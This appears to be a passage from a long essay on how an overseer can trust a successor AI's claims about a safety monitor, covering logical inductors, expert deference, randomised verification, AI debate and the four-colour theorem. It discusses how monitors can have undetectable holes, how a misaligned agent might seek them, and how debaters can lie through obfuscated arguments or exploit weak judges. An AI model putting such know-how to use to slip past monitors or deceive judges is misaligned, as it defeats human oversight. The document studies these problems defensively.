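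The monitor is a similar case. For each possible action, the laboratory could run both monitors and see whether the new one blocks whatever the old one blocks. If it always does, an inductor that considers the actions one by one will eventually assign high probability to agreement before anyone has run the test. This helps with the difficulty Weaver's agent faced, where each case was provable but the general statement was not. It doesn't remove the difficulty, because the inductor's probability for the statement about all actions stays below 1 forever if the theorem prover can never prove that statement.

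Garrabrant and colleagues also show how to build an inductor. Their algorithm lists all efficient traders, limits each one's budget, and combines them into a single firm, with less weight on traders later in the list. On day n it searches for prices at which the firm can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars, whatever the truth is, so the firm's total gain stays below a dollar. If any trader could exploit the market, the firm could too, so no trader can.

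Suitable prices exist only because traders must respond smoothly to them. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its own price on day n is below 80 cents. If traders could buy whenever the price was below 80 cents and sell otherwise, no price would be stable. Because a small change in price can cause only a small change in orders, the market can settle, and the price approaches 80 cents as n grows.

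### What an inductor expects of its later self

The self-trust theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues resembles van Fraassen's principle, with "at least" in place of "exactly". In rough form:

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p

If an inductor now thinks φ unlikely and you ask how likely φ would be, given that the inductor will later be more than 95% confident of it, the answer is at least about 95%. The exact statement concerns a list of claims φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on that a program can write down efficiently, a threshold pₙ for each, and a later day f(n):

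Eₙ[1(φₙ) · Ind(P_f(n)(φₙ) > pₙ)] ≳ pₙ · Eₙ[Ind(P_f(n)(φₙ) > pₙ)]

Here Eₙ is the inductor's expectation on day n, and 1(φₙ) equals 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. Ind is a soft switch that equals 0 if the later probability is at or below pₙ, equals 1 if it is clearly above pₙ, and rises smoothly over a narrow band in between. The sign ≳ means that any shortfall on the left shrinks to zero as n grows. Dividing both sides by the expected value of the switch gives the rough version. The inequality is informative only if the inductor assigns a real chance to the later probability being clearly above pₙ, since otherwise both sides are close to zero.

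The theorem uses a soft switch because strict self-trust would be a mistake. Some sentences are true exactly when the inductor's later probability for them is below 50%. If that later probability will be 50% or more, such a sentence is false, but an inductor that deferred to its later self would still consider it at least 50% likely. The theorem leaves the inductor free to disagree with its later self about these sentences.

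In the Löbian obstacle, A could prove "if B proves this action safe, it is safe" only for actions that A could already prove safe. An inductor can doubt φ and still believe that φ is probably true if its later self becomes confident of it. It can therefore rely on particular conclusions of its later self without having derived them.

A logical inductor still cannot become certain that its logic is sound in general. An inductor based on Peano arithmetic becomes nearly certain, by day n, that no contradiction has a proof shorter than f(n) symbols, for any computable function f, however fast it grows. But the probability it assigns to Peano arithmetic being consistent, with no limit on proof length, never approaches 1. However, it can trust a particular result without first settling that general question.

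### Why the guarantee stops short of a real successor

All of these guarantees concern what happens eventually, and nobody can compute in advance how long that will take. Suppose we had a formula that gave, for every provable claim and every level below 100%, a deadline after which the claim's price stays above that level. We could then decide whether any claim is provable by searching for a proof while checking whether the price misses a deadline. The search would find a proof if one existed, and otherwise the price would miss some deadline, because the price of an unprovable claim settles below $1. But no program can decide provability in a theory that contains enough arithmetic, so no such formula exists. An overseer could therefore run an inductor for a thousand days and still be unable to tell whether its self-trust had become reasonable.

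The algorithm is also extremely slow, and it cannot direct more computation to the claims that matter for a decision. Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors are not for practical use. They compare their work to Ray Solomonoff's theory of ideal prediction, which cannot be computed but has led to methods that people use.

Even a fast inductor would have grounds for trusting only its own later opinions. Roughly, if it undervalued them, traders could profit by buying shares today and selling them at the later price. But nobody is obliged to trade at B's probabilities, so traders can't profit in this way when A undervalues them. A could still learn about B as Hardy learned about Ramanujan, by checking its claims, but the theorem behind that comparison assumes that every claim on the list is provable, so it does not apply if B makes a false claim, even after a million true ones.

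### Total trust in another mind

A's trust in B therefore needs another basis, and philosophers who study deference to experts have a more suitable definition of trust. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) begins with cases where the reflection principle fails even though the expert is good.

Suppose the laboratory thinks the new monitor is equally likely to be good or to have a hole. It knows that B will be 90% confident that the monitor is good if it is good, and 80% confident that it has a hole if it has one. If the laboratory then learns that B is 90% confident that the monitor is good, it should be certain that the monitor is good, because B would otherwise be only 20% confident. Reflection would have the laboratory stop at 90%. It gives the wrong answer here because B is what Dorst and colleagues call modest, meaning that B is unsure whether its own opinion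 is the one that deserves deference. B's modesty is no reason for the laboratory to ignore B.

Some philosophers repair the principle by deferring to the opinion that the expert would hold after learning that it is the expert. Dorst and colleagues show that this repair is too weak. In a reversed version of the example, B is 80% confident of a hole when the monitor is good and 80% confident that the monitor is good when it has a hole. If B learned which opinion was the expert one, it could again work out the truth, so under the repaired principle the laboratory counts as deferring to B, even though anyone who bet on B's actual opinions would lose every time.

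Their own proposal is total trust. You totally trust an expert if, for every quantity X and every number t,

E_you[X | E_expert(X) ≥ t] ≥ t

You totally trust an expert if, for any quantity X and threshold t, your estimate of X is at least t given that the expert's estimate is at least t. Dorst and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to expecting, for every decision, to do at least as well by using the expert's probabilities as by using your own.

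In the original example, suppose switching to the new monitor is worth 10 if it is good and −40 if it has a hole, and keeping the old one is worth 0. On its own, the laboratory values switching at 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 40 = −15, so it keeps the old monitor and gets 0. If the monitor is good, B values switching at 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5, so it switches and gets 10. If there is a hole, B values switching at 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 40 = −30 and keeps the old monitor. The laboratory therefore expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 from letting B decide. If switching to a monitor with a hole were worth −100 instead of −40, B would never switch, and the laboratory would do no worse than by deciding for itself.

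The equivalence is easy to see with two options. If the first is worth 0 and the second is worth an uncertain amount X, the expert picks the second when its estimate of X is at least 0. Total trust implies that you expect X to be at least 0 in those cases, so letting the expert decide is at least as good as always taking the first option. The same reasoning applied to −X implies that you expect X to be at most 0 in the remaining cases, so letting the expert decide is also at least as good as always taking the second.

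Conversely, suppose total trust fails. Then for some X and t, you expect X to be worth less than t in the cases where the expert's estimate is at least t. If the choice is between X and a fixed sum very slightly below t, the expert will take X in exactly the cases where you would prefer the money, so you would rather choose for yourself.

The definition concerns B's probabilities and the laboratory's payoffs. Letting B make the decision requires further justification, because B might have other aims or misreport its probabilities.

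### What evidence could support it

Total trust on every question is far too much to ask. Dorst and colleagues remark that you may defer to a forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last week's bananas. On a single question, total trust is less demanding than perfect calibration. *Local Trust* gives the example of Alice, who is overconfident when she is 75% sure, but you would still do better to let her decide.

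For example, suppose B assigns a probability of 75% to half its claims, and 70% of those are true. It assigns 95% to the other half, and 99% of those are true. Of all the claims to which B assigns at least 75%, 84.5% are true, so B passes the test at that threshold, and it passes at the others too. If acting on a claim makes sense only when the claim is at least 80% likely, an overseer who ignores B's probabilities will act on every claim, whereas B will sensibly leave out the ones it rated at 75%.

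However, total trust only compares letting B decide with ignoring B, and an overseer often has a better option. Suppose acting makes sense only if a claim is at least 72% likely to be true. B will act on claims it rates at 75%, which are true only 70% of the time. An overseer who knows B's record can correct these estimates to 70% and decline to act. The case for letting B decide is strongest when B produces conclusions faster than anyone can correct them.

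The most direct evidence about total trust is a record of B's estimates on similar questions and the correct answers. Mathematical claims are convenient because the overseer can ask B to predict the result of a long computation and then run it. Dorst and colleagues show that total trust is equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as your own on every reasonable measure of accuracy. An overseer can therefore score B's estimates against its own, but a better average score is not enough. B might be much more accurate overall and still be wrong once in a thousand times about claims it rates at 99.99%. Those errors hardly affect the average, but they matter a great deal if a hole in the monitor does 5,000 times as much harm as a faster monitor does good.

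Evidence about how B reached its beliefs also matters, as the Ulysses example suggests. A has better reason to defer if B has seen everything A has seen and has since checked additional cases than if B just came out of a training run with different opinions.

### Demski's work on trust between reasoners

Abram Demski has been trying to turn ideas like these into theorems about AI systems and their successors. In his project description *Seeking Collaborators*, he identifies self-trust as the bottleneck in avoiding harmful self-modification. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues define one decision-maker as trusting another if it would not prefer to modify the other in any of a particular set of ways. This is similar to total trust, since both definitions concern willingness to leave a decision to someone else.

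Their theorems concern agents that follow updateless decision theory, under which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning its present circumstances. In one version, the agent chooses its whole plan at once. For any plan in which it rewrites itself, another produces the same outward behaviour without the rewriting. If rewards depend only on outward behaviour, the two plans are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because a single calculation determines the whole plan, so no decision-maker ever has to trust another.

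In the other version, the agent chooses each action separately, which is more realistic but means its choices can conflict. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice, and the experimenter erases its memory of the first choice. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks it pressed red the first time, it will press red again and get only $5. An agent caught in such a trap would have a reason to modify itself, so the theorem assumes that there are none. Demski and colleagues concede that the agent then trusts itself only because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its own decisions are good. They also try narrower assumptions, and they call all their results mathematical sketches.

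The 2025 theorem also requires a coherent prior and logical omniscience, according to *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a later attempt to extend the work. An agent that already knew every logical consequence of its beliefs would not need to consult a successor about the monitor.

Demski has since turned to a model closer to A's position. In *Abram Demski*, a description of the research he supervises at the MATS training programme, he proposes using one logical inductor to represent human scientific and philosophical progress and another to represent the progress of AI. He asks when one should trust the other, and leaves the question open. His essay *Coherent Care* describes the difficulty of settling on an achievable next theorem. It also raises the possibility that people and AI systems divide up the world using different concepts, a problem none of the results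 above address. B's probability for "the new monitor blocks every action the old one blocks" is useful to A only if A and B mean the same thing by "action" and "block".

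## The case for randomised checks with a known error rate

An overseer can sometimes rely on a successor's answer without assessing the successor itself. Computer scientists have devised checks in which a weak computer asks a stronger one random questions, and a false answer fails with at least a known probability, however clever or dishonest the stronger computer is. Advocates of this approach want A to trust the check instead of trusting B. They accept a small chance of error, provided that A can calculate it and reduce it by asking more questions.

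### Checking a matrix product

Rūsiņš Freivalds, a Latvian computer scientist, devised a simple example in the 1970s. Suppose A gives B two matrices, X and Y, and B returns a matrix Z that it claims is their product. With semicolons separating the rows:

X = [1 2; 3 4], Y = [5 6; 7 8], Z = [19 22; 43 51]

The last entry of Z is wrong and should be 50. To check Z without multiplying X by Y, A tosses a coin for each column to get a vector r of 0s and 1s, and compares X(Yr) with Zr. If Z is correct, the two always agree. If r is (1, 1), then Yr = (11, 15) and X(Yr) = (41, 93), but Zr = (41, 94), so A catches the error. If r is (1, 0), both results are (19, 43) and A misses it. In this example A catches the error whenever the second entry of r is 1, which is half the time.

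Testing a claimed matrix product XY = Z with a random vector r of 0s and 1s catches any wrong Z with probability at least one half. Let D be the difference XY − Z, so that Z passes only if Dr is zero. If Z is wrong, D has a nonzero entry in some column j. We can pair the possible vectors so that the two in each pair differ only in their jth entry. Switching from one to the other changes Dr by a nonzero amount, so Dr cannot be zero for both. At least half of all vectors therefore expose the error. Each repetition with a new random vector at least halves the chance of missing it, and after 20 rounds the chance is below one in a million.

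Freivalds' check saves A no work on a 2-by-2 matrix. But for matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, 20 rounds of the check take about six billion steps, while the schoolbook method takes about a trillion multiplications. If A instead did an ordinary spot check by recomputing 20 random entries of Z, and only one of the hundred million entries was wrong, it would have one chance in five million of finding the error.

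### Testing whether a number is prime

The best-known randomised check is the Miller–Rabin test, which Gary Miller introduced in 1976 and Michael Rabin made random in 1980. To test whether an odd number n is prime, the algorithm halves n − 1 until the result, d, is odd. It picks a random number a between 2 and n − 2, finds the remainder of a^d divided by n, and keeps squaring, taking the remainder each time, until it reaches a^(n−1). If n is prime, the last remainder must be 1, and unless the first remainder is 1, the one just before the first 1 must be n − 1. If either condition fails, n is certainly composite, and a is called a witness.

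For n = 221, which is 13 × 17, halving 220 twice gives d = 55. If a is 2, the remainders are 128, 30 and 16, so the test shows that 221 is composite but doesn't give its factors. If a is 174, the remainders are 47, 220 and 1, so 221 passes.

Rabin proved that if n is composite, at least three-quarters of the possible choices of a are witnesses. A composite number therefore passes k independent rounds with probability at most 4^(−k), which is about 8 × 10^(−31) for k = 50. Even if the computer had only a one-in-a-trillion chance of an undetected hardware fault during the test, such a fault would be more than a billion billion times more likely than a composite number passing all 50 rounds, so further rounds would add almost nothing.

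The bound applies to the chance that a composite number passes. The chance that a number is composite, given that it passed, also depends on how likely it was to be prime beforehand. Roughly one in 1,150 odd thousand-digit numbers is prime, so if a randomly chosen number of this kind passes fifty rounds, the chance that it is composite is at most about 1,150 × 8 × 10^(−31), or 10^(−27).

### Whether a passed test counts as knowledge

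People use numbers that have passed probabilistic primality tests for encryption, but mathematicians add a number to the list of largest known primes only when someone has proved it prime deductively. The philosopher Don Fallis questioned this practice in a 1997 article, "The Epistemic Status of Probabilistic Proof". In *more on probabilistic proofs*, Fallis (1998) asked again whether conventional proofs play an indispensable part in gaining knowledge that probabilistic proofs cannot. He was inclined to think they do not, and wanted the *Annals of Mathematics* to publish results confirmed by probabilistic proofs.

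As Fallis (2002) points out in *What Do Mathematicians Want?*, greater certainty cannot explain why mathematicians prefer proofs to randomised tests. They accept trial division, which means dividing n by every number up to its square root, as a proof that n is prime. For a fifty-digit number that can take around 10^25 divisions, and a slip in any of them could spoil the result. The Miller–Rabin test takes far fewer calculations, so its total chance of error can be lower, even including the chance that a composite number passes by luck. Trial division also gives no more insight into why the number is prime. A deduction carried out perfectly cannot lead to a false conclusion, but Fallis asks how this benefits mathematicians, who do make mistakes. He quotes the mathematician David Harel, who was content with probable answers for "petty, down-to-earth matters such as wealth, health, and survival",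 which are the matters that concern an overseer of AI systems.

Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, defends the mathematicians. He thinks they want proofs to be transferable, meaning that a suitable expert can be convinced by the steps on the page alone, without trusting the author. A Miller–Rabin result fails this standard even if the author prints every number drawn. Someone who wanted to pass off 221 as prime could report having drawn 174, for which 221 passes the test. A large composite number may have a vast number of such misleading choices, and an author could list a hundred of them. The list is good evidence only if the author chose the numbers at random, which the reader cannot tell from the list.

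Agreeing on a standard list in advance does not solve the problem, because an author may be free to look for a composite number that passes with that list. For example, 3,215,031,751 is 151 × 751 × 28,351, but it passes when a is 2, 3, 5 or 7, so a checker that always uses those four values will be wrong about it every time. If the checker instead picks four values at random, the probability that a composite number passes is at most 1 in 256.

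Jackson (2009), in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, replies that readers can run the test with their own random numbers, and that the author's list of numbers is only a record of what one person did. Readers already fill in gaps in ordinary proofs in their own ways, so Jackson sees no reason to demand that everyone follow identical steps. Easwaran had anticipated this reply. He grants that the evidence is reproducible, like a good experiment, but says that a reader who draws new numbers has not received the author's proof. He leaves open whether mathematicians are right to insist on transferability.

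For an overseer, the chance of accepting a false claim matters more than whether the result counts as mathematical knowledge. Fallis is persuasive on that point. But Easwaran's objection means in practice that A should give little weight to a report from B that a number passed fifty rounds. A should take the number from B first and then draw its own random values. In Freivalds' check, A should likewise draw r only after receiving Z, because if B knew that r would be (1, 0), it could put any error in the second column of Z without being caught. If B wrote the software that generates A's random numbers, or can predict its output, A can't rely on its calculated error rate.

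### Interactive proofs

An overseer would like to question a successor about much more than matrix products and prime numbers. In an interactive proof, a checker with limited computing power and access to random numbers exchanges messages with a prover that has unlimited computing power. If the claim is true, an honest prover can convince the checker with probability at least 2/3. If the claim is false, no prover can convince the checker with probability above 1/3. Repeating the exchange and taking the majority verdict can make both error rates arbitrarily small.

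In a toy version of the monitor problem, an action consists of two bits, x and y. The old monitor blocks an action if x is 1, and the new one only if both bits are 1, so the new monitor misses the action 10. The formula x(1 − y) equals 1 for that action and 0 for the other three. Its sum over all four actions is therefore the number of holes, which is 1, but B claims that the sum is 0.

A and B agree to do arithmetic modulo the prime 101, so that the formula also makes sense when x and y are numbers from 0 to 100.

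1. A asks B to add up the formula over y = 0 and y = 1, leaving x as a variable. The true answer is x. But its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 1, which would contradict B's claim, so B has to lie. Suppose it answers 0.
2. A draws a random value for x, say 37. B must now defend the claim that the sum over y is 0 when x is 37, although it is really 37.
3. A asks for the formula with x = 37 and y left as a variable. The true answer is 37(1 − y), but its values at y = 0 and y = 1 add up to 37, so B has to lie again. Suppose it answers 0 again.
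4. A draws a random value for y, say 12, and works out 37 × (1 − 12) for itself. The remainder is 98 instead of 0, so A rejects the claim.

B's answers must be straight-line formulas, and two different lines agree for at most one value. So the chance that B gets away with a false answer is at most 1/101 in each round, and at most about 2% overall. A larger prime makes these chances much smaller. A never adds up the formula over all the actions. If actions had a thousand bits, there would be 2^1000 of them, but A would need only a thousand rounds.

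In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, proved that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of yes-or-no questions that an interactive proof can settle when the checker's running time grows only polynomially with the length of the question. PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Randomness is essential because if B could predict A's questions, it could write out the whole exchange beforehand, and A could verify only claims that have short conventional proofs. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE extends far beyond such claims.

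The laboratory's question about the monitors is in PSPACE if actions have a limited length and both monitors use a moderate amount of memory, so in principle a very weak overseer could verify B's claim without trusting B. But the theorem allows the prover unlimited computing power, and B's limits may be an obstacle. To answer A honestly by the method above, B would have to sum the formula over about 2^1000 actions, which no physical computer could do directly.

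### Debate between AI systems

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way to extend such checks to questions that people must judge in ordinary language. Two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system gave more true and useful information, and training rewards the winner at the loser's expense. Instead of relying on a random question that might have exposed a weak point, the method relies on an opponent to look for it. The proposal depends on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

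In a debate, Alice might tell a judge how many primes there are below 2^100. She must also give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to her total. If the total is false, at least one of these counts is false too, and Bob picks out a false one. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and after a hundred rounds they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test. Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect play, debate lets a polynomial-time judge answer any question in PSPACE, the same class that interactive proofs reach.

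They also consider a case much like B's three-thousand-page argument. Alice says that the first mistake in a very long proof is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Bob replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition. They narrow the dispute step by step to one inference, which the judge may be able to check without understanding all the words in it. Because Alice has named the first mistake, she can't reject earlier steps. Irving and colleagues expected this story to leave readers uneasy, since people may be poor judges of inferences about things they don't understand.

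The only formal experiment in "AI safety via debate" used handwritten digits. The judge, a neural network that saw just six pixels of each image, identified 59.4% of the digits correctly when the pixels were random. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of the images. That figure fell to 74.4% when the liar did not have to commit to a false digit at the start. The debaters could not lie about the pixels, so the judge always had some facts it could rely on.

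### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Bob may know that Alice's conclusion is false and still be unable to find her mistake. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that uses the Miller–Rabin test. Let n be the product of two enormous primes. Bob can use the test to learn that n is composite, but not to find its factors. Alice claims that n is prime. In a simple version of her argument, she divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of n into ten ranges and asserts for each range that it contains no factor of n. One assertion is false, but Bob would have to factor n to know which, and that is the hard problem behind Rabin's encryption system. If he guesses, and Alice divides each range he picks into ten again, his chance of guessing correctly six times in a row is one in a million.

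In this case Bob could explain the Miller–Rabin test to the judge instead. But Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano found in 2020 that the same difficulty, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem, arose when people debated physics questions. Dishonest debaters could often build a long argument for a wrong answer in which experts could not find the error. Honest arguments were also long and could fail because of one bad step, so judges had no clear way to tell the two apart.

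Freivalds' check works because a single wrong entry affects at least half of the possible questions. In an ordinary argument, a mistake affects only the step that contains it, so a judge who examines 20 random steps out of 10,000 has a 0.2% chance of finding the one that is wrong. The PCP theorem, proved in 1992, shows how to rewrite a fully formal proof in a longer form that spreads any error widely. A checker can then catch a false claim at least half the time by reading only a fixed number of randomly chosen symbols, however long the proof is. Nobody knows how to do this for an argument in ordinary language.

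Another answer is to require Alice to write out her entire argument in steps that a person could judge. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed such protocols in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). In these protocols, an honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against a liar who uses exponentially many. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the written-out argument can be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own reasoning is short.

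Under the 2025 protocol, nobody has to write everything out. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, assigns each a probability. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim, and so on, until a person judges the last one. Suppose Alice has offered ten subclaims and neither debater can tell which one is false. Bob says that exactly one is false, and that each is equally likely to be false. So he gives every subclaim a 90% chance of being true but still rejects the argument as a whole. If Alice objects that 90% is too low for one of them, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, which averages to zero. Bob therefore no longer has to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that he can compete with Alice, on average over many questions, using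 not too much more computation than she does.

The drawback is that Bob can also cast doubt on sound arguments. An honest Alice is sure to do well only if her argument is stable, meaning that if no subclaim is wrong with probability above ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε, for some fairly small number ρ. For example, if the conclusion is that most studies of a drug support it, and two-thirds of them do, then ρ is 4, however many studies there are. But if a conclusion needs all of q subclaims to be true, their errors can add up, and ρ is q. The protocol provably takes less work than checking the whole argument only when ρ is much smaller than q. It therefore suits conclusions that rest on a lot of overlapping evidence, but the proven bound doesn't guarantee any reduction in work for a deduction in which every step is essential. To the extent that B's argument about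 the monitor is such a deduction, A will still have to do the work of checking it under prover-estimator debate.

The original preprint defined stability wrongly, which made the theorem, its main result, incorrect as stated. Three mathematicians who then joined as co-authors found and fixed the error, and the version dated July 2026 includes the correction.

### What experiments with debate have measured

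Recent experiments have produced mixed results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studied code and logic problems whose answers a program could verify. Debate beat advice from a single adviser only when both the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In two pairings of models that did not benefit, the judges' rate of checking fell by tens of percentage points once a critic joined. Although the back-and-forth is powerful in theory, removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference on these tasks, and a single independent critique gave most of the benefit.

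Adversarial exchanges can also be hard for weak judges to follow. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a procedure in which two models work through their disagreement together. In one pairing, the cooperative procedure did 6.3% better on average with the weakest judge, but 3.7% and 2.8% worse with stronger ones. This is a problem for debate because the overseer of a powerful successor is likely to be a weak judge. But cooperation is also risky, because two models that share a mistake or an aim will have no disagreement to resolve.

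Training on debates adds another difficulty. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes earlier work in which models trained by debate before a weaker AI judge became more accurate at mathematical reasoning but also learned to exploit the judge. The contrast in the paper's title also matters, because human time is expensive and developers would like AI to do most of the judging.

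Unlike these figures, Freivalds' bound on the error rate holds for every possible wrong answer, even one from a prover far cleverer than any that exists today. An accuracy rate for debate describes only the models, judges and questions tested, and a more persuasive liar could lower it. An overseer who relies on debate is therefore relying partly on the debaters' track record.

A check can have a guaranteed error rate only if the claim is precise. "Z is the product of X and Y" and "n is prime" both have exact meanings. So did the claim in the toy monitor problem, because a formula defined what counted as a hole. If "dangerous" means whatever the laboratory's staff would consider dangerous after careful thought, A has no such formula to evaluate in the last step. Running both monitors on random actions instead would almost certainly miss a hole that consisted of one action in 2^1000, and a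 misaligned agent might search for that action. A can use randomised checks with confidence on the large calculations inside B's argument, but it needs other grounds for accepting the definitions that connect those calculations to real actions.

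## The case from mathematical practice, and the four-colour theorem

Mathematicians constantly rely on theorems whose proofs they have never read. When they need a result from another field, they look it up, check that it applies and cite it. Frans and Kosolosky (2014), in *Mathematical Proofs in Practice*, quote the number theorist Melvyn Nathanson on very long and difficult proofs whose details nobody has time to fill in: "we rely on the judgment of the bosses in the field." Yet mathematics is more reliable than most human reasoning. Perhaps a successor AI could earn trust as a theorem does, from a community that examines its work over time, even if no overseer follows the whole argument.

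### How mathematicians come to believe a theorem

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, by the computer scientists De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), is the best-known account of this process. It describes a proof as a message that mathematicians pass to one another. An author first explains the idea to colleagues at a blackboard and rethinks it if they are unconvinced. If they find it plausible, the author circulates a draft and then sends a polished version to a journal. Referees read it, and a wider audience reads it after publication.

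Belief in a theorem grows as people work with it. Readers restate it in their own terms and often find new proofs. Carl Friedrich Gauss gave at least half a dozen proofs of the law of quadratic reciprocity, a central theorem about prime numbers, and by 1979 there were more than fifty. Other mathematicians generalise a theorem, use it in larger proofs or connect it to another field, and engineers use its equations to design bridges. Any of this work could expose a hidden mistake, so a theorem that has survived it is much more credible than one that has only passed a referee's check.

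De Millo and colleagues thought that a proof alone does little to raise confidence. They described two teams of topologists, one American and one Japanese, who announced contradictory results about the same object. The teams exchanged proofs, and each had good reason to look for a mistake in the other's work, but neither found one. The Japanese team began to reconsider only after a third group produced its own proof of the American result.

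The paper criticized program verification, the practice of proving formally that software meets its specification. De Millo and colleagues imagined a 300-line program with a 20,000-line verification. They argued that nobody would read the verification, explain it to a friend or borrow ideas from it, so no community could form around it, and people could only believe it blindly or not at all. They would presumably have thought the same if B had produced a three-thousand-page formal proof. Leslie Lamport replied in a *Letter to the Editor* that year that they had made excellent observations but drawn the wrong conclusions. He thought they had compared sensible engineering with a form of verification that only its most naive advocates defended.

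De Millo and colleagues warned that engineers who believe a program cannot fail tend to remove its safeguards, so the damage is enormous when it does fail. They called this the Titanic effect. The old monitor is such a safeguard, so the laboratory would be wise to keep running it on at least a sample of actions after the new one takes over, however good B's argument looks.

### Accepting a result on someone's word

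Most people who believe a theorem played no part in checking its proof. The mathematics website Theorem of the Day has a story about a geography teacher who told a class, as fact, that four colours are enough for any map. The proof was months old, and nobody in the class asked to see it.

Philosophers call this source of belief testimony. In the 1990s Tyler Burge argued that, unless people have stronger reasons for doubt, they may accept what someone intelligibly presents as true without first gathering evidence that the speaker is reliable. Burge compared testimony to memory in a long deduction. A mathematician working on line 40 may remember having proved line 3, and that memory keeps the earlier conclusion available without adding a premise to the proof. Malmgren explains in *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?* that Burge thinks perceiving other people's words likewise preserves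 a belief without adding to its justification.

Burge extended this account to computers in "Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds" (1998). On his view, a mathematician can accept a computer's result much as she would accept a colleague's. She can even know it a priori, meaning that her justification does not rest on observation. Malmgren disputes that testimony can give a priori knowledge.

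Burge's exception for stronger reasons for doubt matters more to an overseer than the label does. If B's developers trained it on human approval, its remaining errors will tend to be ones that reviewers miss, as Bowkis and colleagues argue. That is a specific reason for doubt, so A cannot rely on B's word by default and needs evidence about B. Testimony also only passes on a justification that somebody already has, as Fallenstein showed with the example of an endless line of thesis advisors.

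### Kempe's mistake

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map on a plane so that countries with a common border have different colours. Each country must be in one piece, and countries that meet only at a point may share a colour. Francis Guthrie raised the question in 1852. The theorem is a good test of the social account because mathematicians accepted a false proof of it for eleven years, and later accepted a proof that nobody could check by hand.

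Alfred Kempe, a London barrister, published the false proof in 1879. He supposed that some maps need more than four colours and considered one with the fewest countries, a smallest counterexample. Four colours are then enough for any map with fewer countries.

Every map has a country with at most five neighbours. To prove this, we can put a dot in each country and join two dots with a line if their countries share a border. If the drawing has V dots, E lines and F regions, counting the outside as a region, Euler's formula gives V − E + F = 2. Each region has at least three sides and each line is a side of two regions, so 3F ≤ 2E, and therefore E ≤ 3V − 6. The average number of neighbours is 2E/V, which is less than six, so some country has at most five.

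Kempe tried to show that a smallest counterexample could not contain any such country, taking the possible numbers of neighbours in turn.

- **Three or fewer neighbours.** Leave the country blank and colour the others, which is possible because they form a smaller map. The neighbours use at most three colours, so one is free for the blank country.
- **Four neighbours.** The only difficulty arises if the neighbours have four different colours, say red, green, blue and yellow in that order around the blank country. Start from the red neighbour and mark every country that you can reach through red and blue countries alone. If this chain doesn't include the blue neighbour, swap red and blue throughout the chain. The red neighbour turns blue, and red is free. If the chain does include the blue neighbour, it forms a ring with the blank country that separates the green neighbour from the yellow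 one. Swapping green and yellow in the chain that starts from the green neighbour then turns that neighbour yellow, and green is free.
- **Five neighbours.** Kempe made two swaps at once. Either is legitimate alone, but one may turn a yellow country red while the other turns a blue country red, and these two countries may share a border.

Percy Heawood found the mistake in 1890 and drew a map on which the double swap fails. By then Kempe's proof had passed a referee, and Peter Guthrie Tait had published another proof, which was also wrong. But Kempe's overall plan was sound, and Heawood used Kempe's method to prove that five colours are always enough. *Accepted proofs* (Granville, 2023) discusses other flawed proofs that mathematicians could correct because the plan behind them was robust.

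### Unavoidable sets and reducible configurations

Later mathematicians put Kempe's plan in more general terms. A configuration is a small arrangement of neighbouring countries. A set of configurations is unavoidable if any smallest counterexample would have to contain at least one of them. A configuration is reducible if no smallest counterexample can contain it. Finding an unavoidable set in which every configuration is reducible is enough to prove the theorem.

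The simplest reducible configuration that needs a colour swap is a country with four neighbours. Kempe's unavoidable set consisted of countries with at most five neighbours, and his proof failed only because he could not show that a country with exactly five was reducible. His successors looked for larger clusters of countries to replace the single country with five neighbours.

They found these clusters with an accounting method called discharging. In a smallest counterexample, every country has at least five neighbours, and we can assume that exactly three countries meet at every corner. The method gives each country a score of 6 minus its number of neighbours. By Euler's formula, the scores add up to 12. Only countries with five neighbours have a positive score, which is 1.

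Now suppose that no five-neighbour country borders a country with five or six neighbours. Let each five-neighbour country give 1/5 to each of its neighbours, which leaves it with 0. A country with seven neighbours starts at −1. Neighbours next to each other around it share a border, so at most three of them can be five-neighbour countries. It receives at most 3/5 and stays below 0. Countries with more than seven neighbours also stay below 0, and those with six stay at 0. The total can't be 12, so the supposition is false, and any smallest counterexample must contain a five-neighbour country next to one with five or six neighbours.

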